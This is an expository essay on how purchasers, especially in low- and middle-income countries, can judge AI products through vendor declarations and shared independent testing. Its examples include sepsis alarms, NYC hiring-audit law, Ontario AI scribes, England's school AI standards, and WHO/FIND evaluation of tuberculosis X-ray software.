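The economic case for declarations starts from the problem that good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) illustrated this with used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers can't see. Suppose half the AI tutors on offer are good, worth $10,000 a year to an education office and costing $7,000 to supply. The other half are poor, worth $2,000 and costing $1,000. An office that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $6,000. Vendors of good tutors lose money at that price and leave, so the office can buy only poor tutors, for which it will pay at most $2,000.

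If good vendors could show that they were good, they could stay in the market. The argument for self-attestation is that they can:

1. Vendors know their products better than anyone else does.
2. Telling buyers what they know costs vendors little.
3. Vendors of good products will therefore disclose it.
4. Buyers will punish vendors that stay silent or make false claims.
5. So buyers can learn what they need from what vendors disclose.

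In separate 1981 papers, the economists Grossman and Milgrom showed how a vendor's silence could reveal a bad product. Suppose four vendors have tested their AI tutors and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each may publish its score or keep quiet, but none can lie. The vendor with 90 publishes. The purchasing office now reasons that the other three average 50, so the vendor with 70 gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 40, so the vendor with 50 also has a reason to publish, and the office can infer that the last vendor has the lowest score.

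This reasoning holds only if vendors can't lie and can publish at no cost, and if buyers know that the scores exist and assume the worst of any vendor that withholds one. If the office instead assumes that a silent vendor is about average, at 60, the vendors with scores of 50 and 30 do better to say nothing.

### What vendors know, and what it costs them to tell

Vendors know more about their products than about how buyers will use them, but even their product knowledge has gaps. Vendors who built on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about the original training data. No vendor knows in advance how its product will behave with a particular buyer's patients or pupils.

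The best-documented case is an alarm used in American hospitals for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health records, released the predictive model behind it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually score such models by the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first version gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one test.

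The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest this was partly because the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

Epic revised the model in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. This time the independent AUROC, 0.82 to 0.92, was consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported at three sites. But when the alarm was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to check roughly four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, a workload that a hospital could not have predicted from Epic's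 AUROC. The score at which the alarm caught 60 per cent of cases also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients.

A buyer would also have had trouble finding Epic's figure. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 video meeting with two people from the company as their source. A better version helps only the organisations that install it, and by Epic's own count, more than 100 were still using the original model in August 2025.

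Vendors have to pay for tests before they have results to disclose, and publishing those results can cost them more. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they wrote to an American public agency might reach a competitor through a public-records request. One called its methods "our edge". Small firms without lawyers worried most. A buyer can reduce this risk by agreeing to keep technical details confidential, but then other buyers learn nothing from the answers.

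### Whether good vendors speak up

Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3, for substantive disclosure. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets scoring 3. Twenty-two scored 1 on training data, and 21 reported no performance results, although 18 of those 21 named a measure such as accuracy.

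The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, which another party could have repeated. One answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time needed to write reports, which does not show whether the reports were accurate. The interviews help to explain these answers. Several vendors saw the public registry as a place to attract customers, and the coalition's review mostly checks that a sheet is complete.

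Thirty-nine sheets from one country are a small sample, and a sparse answer doesn't prove that a product is poor. But this second point is also the problem for the third premise. Some of the vendors who gave no results presumably have good products and kept quiet because they lost nothing by doing so.

The owners of the underlying models behave similarly. Their average score fell in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the 13 companies ranged from 95 out of 100 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. If withholding information revealed that a product was bad, we would expect companies' scores to rise together. Of the six companies included in all three annual editions, Meta scored highest in the first and lowest in the latest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index suggests that large companies may want to avoid a very low rank but have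 little to gain from a high one.

The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers insist on answers, but 13 companies are too few to be sure, and scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into dealing with the index. The index measures openness, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its models are the best. For a buyer reading a model card, the most useful finding may be that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones.

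### Whether anyone punishes silence or error

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary online. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, and American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An independent auditor does the calculation, although the employer pays for it. The arrangement still partly resembles self-attestation, because the employer decides whether the law covers its tool and publishes the result itself.

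For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have had no such tool, some may have decided that theirs was out of scope, and some may have posted the report where it was hard to find. An outsider could not tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers call "null compliance". The economists' argument depends on job seekers thinking badly of an employer that discloses nothing, but they have no reason to do so when the employer may have nothing to report.

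Employers also had a reason not to publish audits. Ignoring the law could cost them at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a published audit that showed discrimination could help someone sue them for much more.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding the reports that did exist, 44 documents covering 116 audits. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. For audits that gave the number of applicants with missing data, the researchers calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28 per cent could if they resembled the other applicants. In some audits, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the result had no connection with the tool. The reports lacked version numbers, so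 a reader comparing 2023 with 2024 couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

New York State's comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. When they phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined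 to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for a firm that conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

Buyers also often fail to penalise vendors that disclose nothing. Partnership on AI reports that demand for independent assurance is low, partly because few deployers know what it could offer them. Ontario's procurement agency, for example, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In May 2026 the auditor general, Shelley Spence, said there were gaps in how the agency had evaluated the scribes, including accuracy issues and missing security and privacy documents, according to the radio station CJME. Doctors who use scribes, writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, thought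 the main finding was that the agency had relied on vendors' own information without independent verification.

The test that exposed the faults consisted of only two simulated consultations, which all 20 products transcribed, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Every product had at least one problem. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, reports that more than half of the products recorded wrong medical information (such as the wrong drug), 45 per cent invented content and 30 per cent left something out.

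Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that these were 2024-era products, that newer ones are better and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will check the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute says the findings cover tools in use up to summer 2025, but Falk is right that they don't describe today's scribes. Two conversations are also far too few to estimate an error rate. His point about checking is weaker, because clinicians in the Kenyan safety review carried more than half of the assistant's potentially harmful recommendations into their final notes, at least in part. An agency that can arrange two role-played consultations also has little excuse for approving 20 products on paperwork.

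### Making a claim checkable

Self-attestation can still work if vendors make checkable claims in a common format and face a penalty for false ones. A form with separate boxes for the score, the number of test cases and the version makes it obvious when a vendor leaves one out, whereas an open question lets the vendor write about its commitment to accuracy without giving a score.

The penalty for a false claim need not be large if the buyer is likely to detect it. Suppose a false claim would earn a vendor $6,000 in profit. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed $120,000 to make lying unprofitable, and no small NGO can impose that. If the NGO's own test would catch the false claim 60 per cent of the time, a penalty of just over $10,000 is enough. A cheap local test therefore protects a small buyer better than a severe penalty clause that will never be enforced.

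Take the claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The vendor of the NGO's chatbot could rewrite it like this:

> Version 3.2 of the chatbot answered 180 of 200 questions correctly in May. Families the NGO serves had asked these questions in their own language about identity papers, cash grants and clinics. Two of the NGO's caseworkers judged each answer against the current official rules. Two of the wrong answers could have cost a family a grant. The NGO holds all the questions, answers and judgements. After every version change, we will repeat the test with 200 new questions of the same kind and refund three months' fees if fewer than 170 answers are correct.

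The figure is still 90 per cent, but the NGO now knows what it refers to and can dispute it. It also knows how many of the mistakes were serious, which an average doesn't show. An honest vendor takes little risk in making the promise. If the chatbot really gets 90 per cent of such questions right, it will score below 170 by bad luck in only about one test in 100. A chatbot that gets 80 per cent right would reach 170 about one time in 20.

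### England's standards for AI in schools

A small buyer can use requirements that already exist. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what AI products should do before schools in England regard them as safe. It has 13 headings, including filtering, privacy, security and testing. In January 2026 the department added four, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. More than 1,000 pupils had taken part in discussions beforehand, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

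Some of the requirements are so loose that no vendor could fail them. Developers should carry out "sufficient testing", and the product should "consistently perform as intended". Others are precise enough for a teacher to check in a few minutes. A tutor should give hints, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should not flatter pupils or tell them that nobody else will understand them. When a pupil reaches a time limit, the session should stop until a teacher resets it.

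The document names no body that checks products against the standards, so vendors declare their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department to develop the standards, so they knew them well and had a stake in them. Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials, claimed to exceed the standards in Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*.

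Both companies' products are mainly for teachers, while most of the strictest standards, such as those on filtering and cognitive development, concern products that pupils use. A declaration for a lesson-planning tool therefore doesn't show how a vendor's pupil tutor would behave. The meaning of the standards is also still being worked out. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, from the University of Oxford, invites examples because the department wants to show what the standards mean in practice.

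A school in an LMIC could borrow the precise requirements almost as they stand, but would have to change much of the rest.

| Standard in England | What a school elsewhere would do with it |
|---|---|
| Full solution only after a genuine attempt | Keep it, and try it with real exercises |
| Filtering of harmful content in multiple languages | Keep it, and name the pupils' own languages |
| Alerts to the school's safeguarding lead | Appoint someone first if the school has no such post |
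| A record of how long each pupil uses the product | Rewrite it if pupils share devices, as they did in the Sierra Leonean trial |
| Compliance with UK data-protection law | Replace it with the law of the country |

The borrowed list would still not cover whether the tutor follows the national curriculum or works on a weak connection, and a product could meet every item without teaching anyone mathematics. The department expects vendors to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", and the school can ask for that evidence specifically. The school should not accept a declaration written for England instead, because it applies to the tutor's use in another language and perhaps to another version.

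### When a declaration is enough

For many tools, asking for more than a vendor's declaration would be wasteful. If an education office uses software to draft its timetable, staff will notice a mistake as soon as two classes turn up in the same room, and they can correct it the same day. An independent test could cost more than the subscription, and requiring one for every product would shut out small local vendors first. The declaration is adequate here because the people who use the tool can see its errors and correct them. A patient whose tuberculosis is missed by screening software can do neither, just as parents could not detect the contamination in cough syrups that have killed children.

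The declaration should then become part of the contract. The GovAI Coalition publishes a template vendor agreement alongside its FactSheet and invites others to adapt both. An LMIC buyer will rarely be able to sue a company abroad, so it is better off paying in instalments and stopping if a stated fact proves false. It may also want the right to inspect the vendor's records.

Even a declaration with little detail helps a buyer work out what to ask next. One vendor wrote on its FactSheet that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A buyer can then ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and what they have changed. An official told Kuehnert and colleagues that one vendor had answered candidly, if imperfectly, because it did not expect a trap.

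Vendors will stop disclosing weaknesses if buyers penalise them for it, so a contract should penalise false statements but not unwelcome true ones. A vendor that admits its X-ray software performs poorly on children has told the health ministry where not to use it. If the ministry drops that vendor from its list and keeps a rival that left the answer blank, both vendors will leave it blank next year.

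## Shared testing bodies

A shared testing body does the testing that buyers would otherwise duplicate and gives them all the results. If thirty health ministries each tested all the X-ray software for tuberculosis on the market, for example, most of their work would be the same. Shared testing is most developed for this software, and a ministry can now look up which products have passed an independent test. It is much less developed for AI tutors and aid chatbots, partly because a larger share of the work has to be repeated for each buyer.

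### What sharing saves, and who pays

Part of a test's cost is fixed. Collecting the X-rays, finding out which patients had tuberculosis, installing the software and analysing the results cost the same whether one ministry uses the findings or fifty do. The rest is local, because each ministry still has to set a threshold for its own clinics and each NGO has to check a chatbot in the language of the families it serves. Sharing saves money only on the fixed part, as these invented figures for 30 buyers show.

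| Invented figures | X-ray software | Aid chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of the test | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Local cost for each buyer | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per buyer if each tests alone | $310,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost per buyer if 30 share the fixed part | $20,000 | about $20,700 |
| Saving | 94% | 48% |

Even a large saving does not ensure that anyone pays for the test. Suppose the X-ray results are worth $50,000 to each ministry because they help it avoid a poor product. Together the 30 ministries would gain $1.5 million from a test that costs $300,000, but none would pay $300,000 alone. If each contributed $10,000, each would gain more than it paid. But a ministry that contributed nothing would do even better, since it could read the published results for free, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which is known as the free-rider problem. The body could show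 the results only to ministries that paid, but that would shut out the poorest ones, even though letting them read the results would cost nothing.

Governments of rich countries have paid for shared testing of tuberculosis software. Canada funded the South African comparison described below, and Germany's education and research ministry supported the main test library. Vendors could pay instead, and would have good reason to if buyers required a test, but the tester would then depend financially on the companies it was judging.

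### How to test X-ray software without the vendor

FIND, a Geneva non-profit that works on diagnostic tests, has assembled almost 20,000 chest X-rays from several countries in five of WHO's regions. It does not share them with developers of computer-aided detection (CAD) software, according to *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025). Such a library is a sealed test set, which developers cannot see or train on before the test. Otherwise, software could score well by having learned the particular images.

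Even with a sealed test set, a vendor can use the scores to pick its best-scoring version and publish only that result. Suppose it submits ten versions of its software, each of which would find 90 per cent of cases in the long run. On a test with 258 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured figure by about two percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the ten will on average appear to find about 93 per cent. Real versions of one product share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the best score would still make the product look better than it is. A testing body can prevent this by limiting attempts, publishing every result or adding new cases.

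The testing body also has to keep the vendor away from the computer during the test. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* (Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) describes how FIND does this. Each company installs its software on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that FIND controls. FIND then blocks the company's access and runs the X-rays through the software.

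A study in Viet Nam shows the more common arrangement. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) sent 1,466 X-rays to DeepTek, which makes the Genki software, and DeepTek returned the scores. Nothing suggests that DeepTek did anything improper. But because the company has had the images, they can't serve as a sealed test set for later versions of its software. Readers also have to trust that it ran the stated version in the ordinary way.

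The test also needs an answer key that does not come from reading the X-rays. If the key were radiologists' opinions, the test would measure how often the software agreed with radiologists, including when they were wrong. The main tuberculosis comparisons therefore use a bacteriological reference standard, in which a laboratory looks for the bacterium in sputum by growing it or detecting its genetic material. This is expensive, so researchers often test only people who look ill. In the Vietnamese study, nobody whose X-ray looked normal to both a radiologist and another company's software had a sputum test. The researchers counted all these people as free of tuberculosis, so Genki would be scored as correct for missing any case that both the radiologist and the other software had missed.

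The last step is to set a pass mark. Each product uses its own scoring scale, so comparing products at the same score would be meaningless. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, which explains its 2021 recommendation, describes how evaluators instead set each product to the threshold at which it found 90 per cent of cases, then compared specificity. The standard to beat was the performance of human readers in the same studies. The experts who judged the results did not know which brand was which.

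The accuracy of both the software and the human readers varied between settings, and the two ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between them. They accepted the three products they had reviewed, which were those with European safety marking by January 2020. Later brands would qualify without a new recommendation for each if an outside test showed that they were no worse than those three, but somebody still had to run the tests.

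### Twelve products in South Africa

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test on X-rays from a national survey in South Africa. The researchers included all 258 eligible people whose laboratory results showed tuberculosis and 516 chosen at random from those whose results did not. Stop TB Partnership, an international body in Geneva, kept the images on its own server, and the researchers ran each product there or on a cloud server. They sent no study data to the developers, who saw only four sample files that were used to check that the software worked and then left out of the study.

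The 12 products differed a great deal in AUROC, the measure used earlier for Epic's sepsis alarm. Lunit and Nexus came close to 0.9, while XrayAME, RADIFY and TiSepX-TB fell below 0.8. According to Stop TB Partnership's summary, only one product met WHO's target for a triage test, which is 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity. All 12 were commercially available, and a ministry would have had trouble telling them apart from their brochures alone.

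The same score meant different things in different products. Some manufacturers recommend 0.5, the middle of the scale, as the threshold. Half of the people with tuberculosis scored 0.46 or lower on ChestEye, so that threshold would have missed more than half of them. With Lunit it would have caught at least three-quarters, because only a quarter scored below 0.70. Suitable thresholds also differed between versions of the same product. A ministry that switched products but kept its old threshold could miss far more cases than it would by choosing a slightly weaker product.

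The comparison is better for ranking products than for predicting how they will perform in a clinic. A third of the sample had tuberculosis, compared with about 2 per cent in the survey. The sample also excluded people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray, because they had not given sputum. The products generally did worst with older people, people who had had tuberculosis before and people with HIV. A single ranking would have hidden these differences, which matter a great deal to a ministry in southern Africa.

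Taking part was voluntary. The researchers invited 13 companies, and JLK, RadiSen and VUNO declined. As with leaving parts of a FactSheet blank, refusing does a company little harm unless buyers ask why. Two other companies asked to join. One was Nexus, a South African firm using a model from Google Research. Nexus asked as soon as its product entered the market in December 2023, and it did about as well as Lunit, which WHO had already reviewed. An independent test may be the cheapest way for a good but unknown vendor to prove its quality.

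### From FIND's test to WHO's list

In 2024 WHO invited all manufacturers of TB detection software to submit their products, and FIND tested the entries on its platform. An advisory group met in Geneva in January 2025 to consider the results. In June WHO announced that six products met its standards for screening people aged 15 and over, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), from EATG, a European network of HIV activists. WHO had reviewed earlier versions of three of them, CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR, for its first recommendation. The three additions are DrAid, Genki and InferRead DR Chest.

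WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), includes FIND's full report as an annex and gives separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities. The distinction matters because fewer than 5 per cent of people in a typical community screening programme have tuberculosis, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms or other signs. The disease may also be at an earlier stage in people who have not sought care, which makes it harder to see on an X-ray.

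A place on the list is much better evidence than a vendor's declaration, but a product's absence is hard to interpret. Nexus is absent although it did well in South Africa. WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) counts 17 other products that were ready for sale, awaiting certification or still in development in August 2025. Some may have failed the test, and others may never have entered it. The list would be more useful to buyers if it also named the products that failed.

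Even with a listed product, the ministry still has to calibrate the software for its own population. WHO's recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, and neither it nor the 2025 statement sets a universal threshold, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on how well such software works for different groups of patients. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* also sets out minimum requirements for manufacturers that seek prequalification.

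Once a testing body has the machines and the vendors' software, it can investigate further questions with little extra work. One worry about replacing radiologists with software built for tuberculosis was that people with lung cancer or heart failure would be sent home. Sebastian and colleagues used FIND's platform to run three products on 517 abnormal X-rays from a German hospital, none from a patient with diagnosed tuberculosis. The products flagged 97, 94 and 87 per cent of them as abnormal. Of 59 X-rays from patients with cancer in the lungs, they classified two, one and five as normal.

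The software was worse at identifying what was wrong. Lunit's product suggested tuberculosis in 24 per cent of these patients and qXR in 29 per cent, while DrAid, which missed more abnormal X-rays than any other product, suggested it in only 2 per cent. A clinic that relied on the tuberculosis result alone would get different mistakes depending on the product it used. The German patients were mostly elderly and almost none had HIV, so the error rates could differ elsewhere, but the study gives ministries a reason to look at the software's other findings as well as its tuberculosis result.

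A shared test can also help buyers negotiate. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Unitaid, a global health funder, announced price agreements for Genki and CAD4TB. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can now pay $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray unit, down from $7,000 to $12,000, according to CHAI (2026). The announcement cites WHO's list as evidence that both products meet WHO's standards. The list may also have helped lower the price, because a negotiator can press a vendor harder when five other products have passed the same test.

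### The malaria precedent

WHO and FIND had already used this model for rapid malaria tests, which detect the parasite's proteins in a drop of blood. In the 1990s and 2000s, manufacturers sold these tests in markets with little regulation, and health workers had good reason to doubt a negative result. Between 2008 and 2018, WHO, FIND and their partners ran eight rounds of testing. Laboratories tested every product on the same kinds of samples, including blood with few parasites and blood with none, and WHO published the results by brand.

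To pass, a product had to score at least 75 per cent on the samples with few parasites and stay below set limits for false alarms and failed tests. About a quarter of the products met all the criteria in the first round, and about four-fifths did in the last. WHO included the criteria in its procurement advice, and the large international funders and buyers used them, so a manufacturer whose product failed risked losing its biggest customers.

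The improvement may be partly due to which products entered each round. Products that manufacturers chose to resubmit did better the second time, whereas those retested only because the programme required it did not. This suggests that some companies improved their products to pass. Publishing the results might not have achieved this if buyers had not acted on them.

Shared testing is harder to maintain for software. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that makers of laboratory tests for tuberculosis seldom release new versions and usually give them new names. X-ray software changes regularly under the same brand, and a chatbot may change more often than that.

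### When there is no single right answer

A tester can check a reading of an X-ray in the library against the person's sputum test result, but there is no single correct answer to compare a chatbot's reply with. A mother who asks the NGO's chatbot how to replace her child's birth certificate could get a dozen good answers, all worded differently, and some bad ones that sound just as confident. To score them, a tester needs a rubric that lists what an answer must and must not contain. Caseworkers might require the right office, the documents to bring and the correct fee, and fail any answer that tells her to pay a middleman.

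Much of that rubric is useless to an NGO in a neighbouring country, where the office and the fee are different, which is why the chatbot in the invented example has a high local cost. A mathematics tutor is easier to test centrally because the criteria for a good hint are much the same in Freetown and Lahore, even if the language and the order of topics differ. The hint should address the pupil's actual mistake without giving away the solution too early.

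Experts still disagree when they use a rubric. Suppose two caseworkers mark the same 100 answers and agree on 85. If each passes 90 per cent of answers, they would agree on about 82 even if they marked at random. A testing body should therefore report agreement beyond chance and rewrite the parts of the rubric on which experts disagree. It should also count dangerous answers separately.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers increasingly have another AI model mark them against the rubric. An AI grader is cheap and can repeat the test after every update. But it may score long or fluent answers above correct ones. It may also share the weaknesses of the chatbot it is marking, especially if both come from the same company. The problem is likely to be worst in languages with little written material online, where the grader may not understand an answer well enough to spot its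 errors.

Such a grader can make a chatbot look better in the language where the grader is weaker. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in both English and a local language, and the grader passes every correct answer. If the grader also passes one in ten wrong answers in English and four in ten in the local language, the chatbot scores 82 in English and 88 in the local language. An NGO that compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the chatbot worked better for the families than for English speakers.

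People who speak the language can correct the grader's score without marking every answer. If caseworkers check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed and find that 9 per cent were wrong, a score of 88 falls to about 80. They should also check some of the answers it failed, in case it is rejecting good answers in a dialect it handles poorly. The number of answers they need to check depends on how precise the result has to be, not on the size of the test.

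Keeping the questions secret is harder too. FIND can keep its test images from vendors because the X-ray software runs on a machine that FIND controls. A chatbot built on GPT, Claude or Gemini normally runs on the model owner's computers, so the tester has to send each question there, and the vendor's system may record it on the way. A contract can forbid the companies to keep the questions or train on them, but the tester can't easily check that they comply. It is safer to treat every question as used up once the tester has sent it, and to write new ones for the next round.

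Public benchmarks have a worse version of this problem. Anyone who collects training data from the internet may pick up the questions and answers by accident, and the owners of the main models don't adequately disclose overlaps between their training data and the benchmarks. A testing body could publish a few sample questions, so that outsiders can judge whether the test is sensible, and keep the rest private. Unlike the maker of a one-off benchmark, it would then have to pay for new questions every year.

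### Who tests chatbots and school products

For general AI systems, the nearest equivalent to the tuberculosis test comes from MLCommons, an industry association that develops benchmarks. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme backed by companies including KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to run the programme's private benchmarks on their systems before release, and MLCommons aims to turn the results into a risk label that non-specialists can read. It also plans a framework for tests in particular languages, regions and industries.

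The programme could fill a gap because, as MLCommons points out, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify what a model has to score. But the announcement describes plans and gives no test results. Google and Microsoft also sell AI systems of the kind the label would cover. Their money may make the programme possible, but a buyer should still want to know whether they can influence the questions, the pass mark or the decision to publish a bad result.

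The service will offer developers practice tests and official tests. Practice tests help honest developers find faults early, but they also let developers adjust a model to do well on familiar kinds of questions without making it safer in other respects. The official tests therefore need to differ from the practice tests in more than wording, perhaps by including languages and situations that the practice tests do not cover.

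Governments have paid for some shared work, including the 2025 joint exercise in ten languages. An NGO can use its findings to decide where to look for problems, but the agencies tested models, not the products that vendors build on them. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up in 2023, comes closer to testing finished products. It publishes free testing software, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that paired organisations using AI with specialist testing firms. The pairs tested different applications for different risks, so the pilot is more useful for learning testing methods than for ranking applications. The foundation's leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft.

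For schools, AI-for-Education, an initiative that focuses on LMICs, has published a benchmark of teaching knowledge that draws on Chilean teacher examinations. Its questions are multiple-choice, which avoids having to mark open answers. The results can help a vendor choose an underlying model, but they can't show the education office how an AI tutor built on that model will respond to a confused 13-year-old.

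Other bodies review whole school products. In India, EdTech Tulna, a project of the philanthropic Central Square Foundation and the technical university IIT Bombay, publishes expert reviews of products' content, teaching method and design. UNICEF's Learning Cabinet is a catalogue of reviewed education tools. Reviews like these suit a product with a fixed set of lessons, which experts can read from beginning to end. An AI tutor writes something new for every pupil, so a reviewer has to hold many conversations with it, sometimes playing a pupil who is stuck, bored or upset.

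None of these programmes yet gives the education office a list of named products that an outsider has tested on sealed cases against a published standard, as the health ministry has. Several education offices could pool their own tests, which may be the closest substitute. If ten offices each wrote 30 exercises with typical pupil mistakes, they would share 300, and each would need to mark only a tenth of the answers.

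### Capture, delay and the wrong test

Vendors have an incentive to influence a shared testing body. They might fund it, supply its experts or threaten to withdraw their products if it raises the pass mark. The tuberculosis tests are partly protected because governments fund them and vendors cannot access the images. In WHO's first review, the experts also did not know the brands. But companies still decide whether to take part. Donors and ministries could change that by refusing to buy any product whose maker had declined a test.

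It also matters whether the people judging the results are independent of the organisation that ran the test. The advisory group for WHO's 2025 statement included a member from FIND, which had run the test. Such a group might find it harder to conclude that the test itself was flawed, although there are few experts in this field and a FIND employee has no obvious reason to favour one vendor. Publishing the method and full results, as the statement's annex does, lets others look for flaws the group missed.

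Delay is a more serious weakness. WHO's first recommendation, in 2021, was based partly on evidence about version 6 of CAD4TB and version 2 of qXR. Qin and colleagues began inviting companies in January 2021 and tested version 7 of CAD4TB and version 3 of qXR. They published their results in July 2024, and WHO's list of six products followed in June 2025. A ministry that waited for each official result would always have been choosing among products that had changed since they were tested.

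An unnoticed software update can increase the number of laboratory tests needed. In Vietnam, Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of Lunit's software on X-rays from the same 2,708 people, of whom 280 had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version found 253 cases and flagged 1,568 people for a laboratory test. At the same threshold, the newer version found 270 cases but flagged 2,138 people, an increase of 36 per cent, or about 34 extra tests for each extra case. Specificity fell from 45.8 to 23.1 per cent.

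When the researchers raised the new version's threshold to 0.48, it again found 253 cases and sent only slightly more people for tests than the old one had. The new version had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.76), but it was not clearly better at a setting that a programme might use. The researchers say developers give little guidance on what has changed between versions or how programmes should respond. Under the new price agreements, updates come with the licence, so more ministries may receive new versions without asking for them.

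A shared body is better placed than a ministry to deal with this because it already has the images and the laboratory results. Testing a new version mainly means running the software again. Stop TB Partnership has used 12,890 X-rays to compare new versions of CAD4TB and qXR with the ones WHO had evaluated. If vendors had to submit each version before releasing it, the body could publish the new version's accuracy and the threshold at which it matches the old version's sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field, recommends explicit version control and a new check after every substantial update. It adds that a central test doesn't replace a short local study of whether the chosen threshold works.

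The hardest objection to answer is that one body may set the wrong test for everyone. If 30 ministries run separate tests, their mistakes will differ, and some will notice a fault that others have missed. If all 30 rely on one library with too few people with HIV, they may all buy software that works badly for those patients. A product's score can also differ greatly between libraries. Lunit's software had an AUROC near 0.9 in South Africa, but two other versions of it scored below 0.8 in the Vietnamese comparison. Most people in the Vietnamese library had X-rays that a radiologist had already marked as suspicious, which makes the sick and the healthy harder to tell apart.

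A central test can also leave out the equipment some clinics rely on. WHO's original recommendation covers digital X-rays but gives no firm guidance on film, which many clinics in poorer countries still use. *Bridging the analog divide* tested Genki on digital X-rays and on mobile-phone photographs of the same X-rays printed on film. At settings that found about 91 per cent of cases, the software cleared 89 per cent of healthy people from digital files and 81 per cent from photographs. A testing body with only digital files would have missed this difference, which matters to a ministry whose clinics use film.

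These are good reasons to keep more than one library and to report results by country and patient group as well as overall. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) takes this approach to testing seven products on adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks in seven countries, including Madagascar and Viet Nam. A ministry elsewhere can then look at the results from the country most like its own. A second library also provides a check on the first, and in the invented example it would add only $10,000 to each of the 30 ministries' bills.

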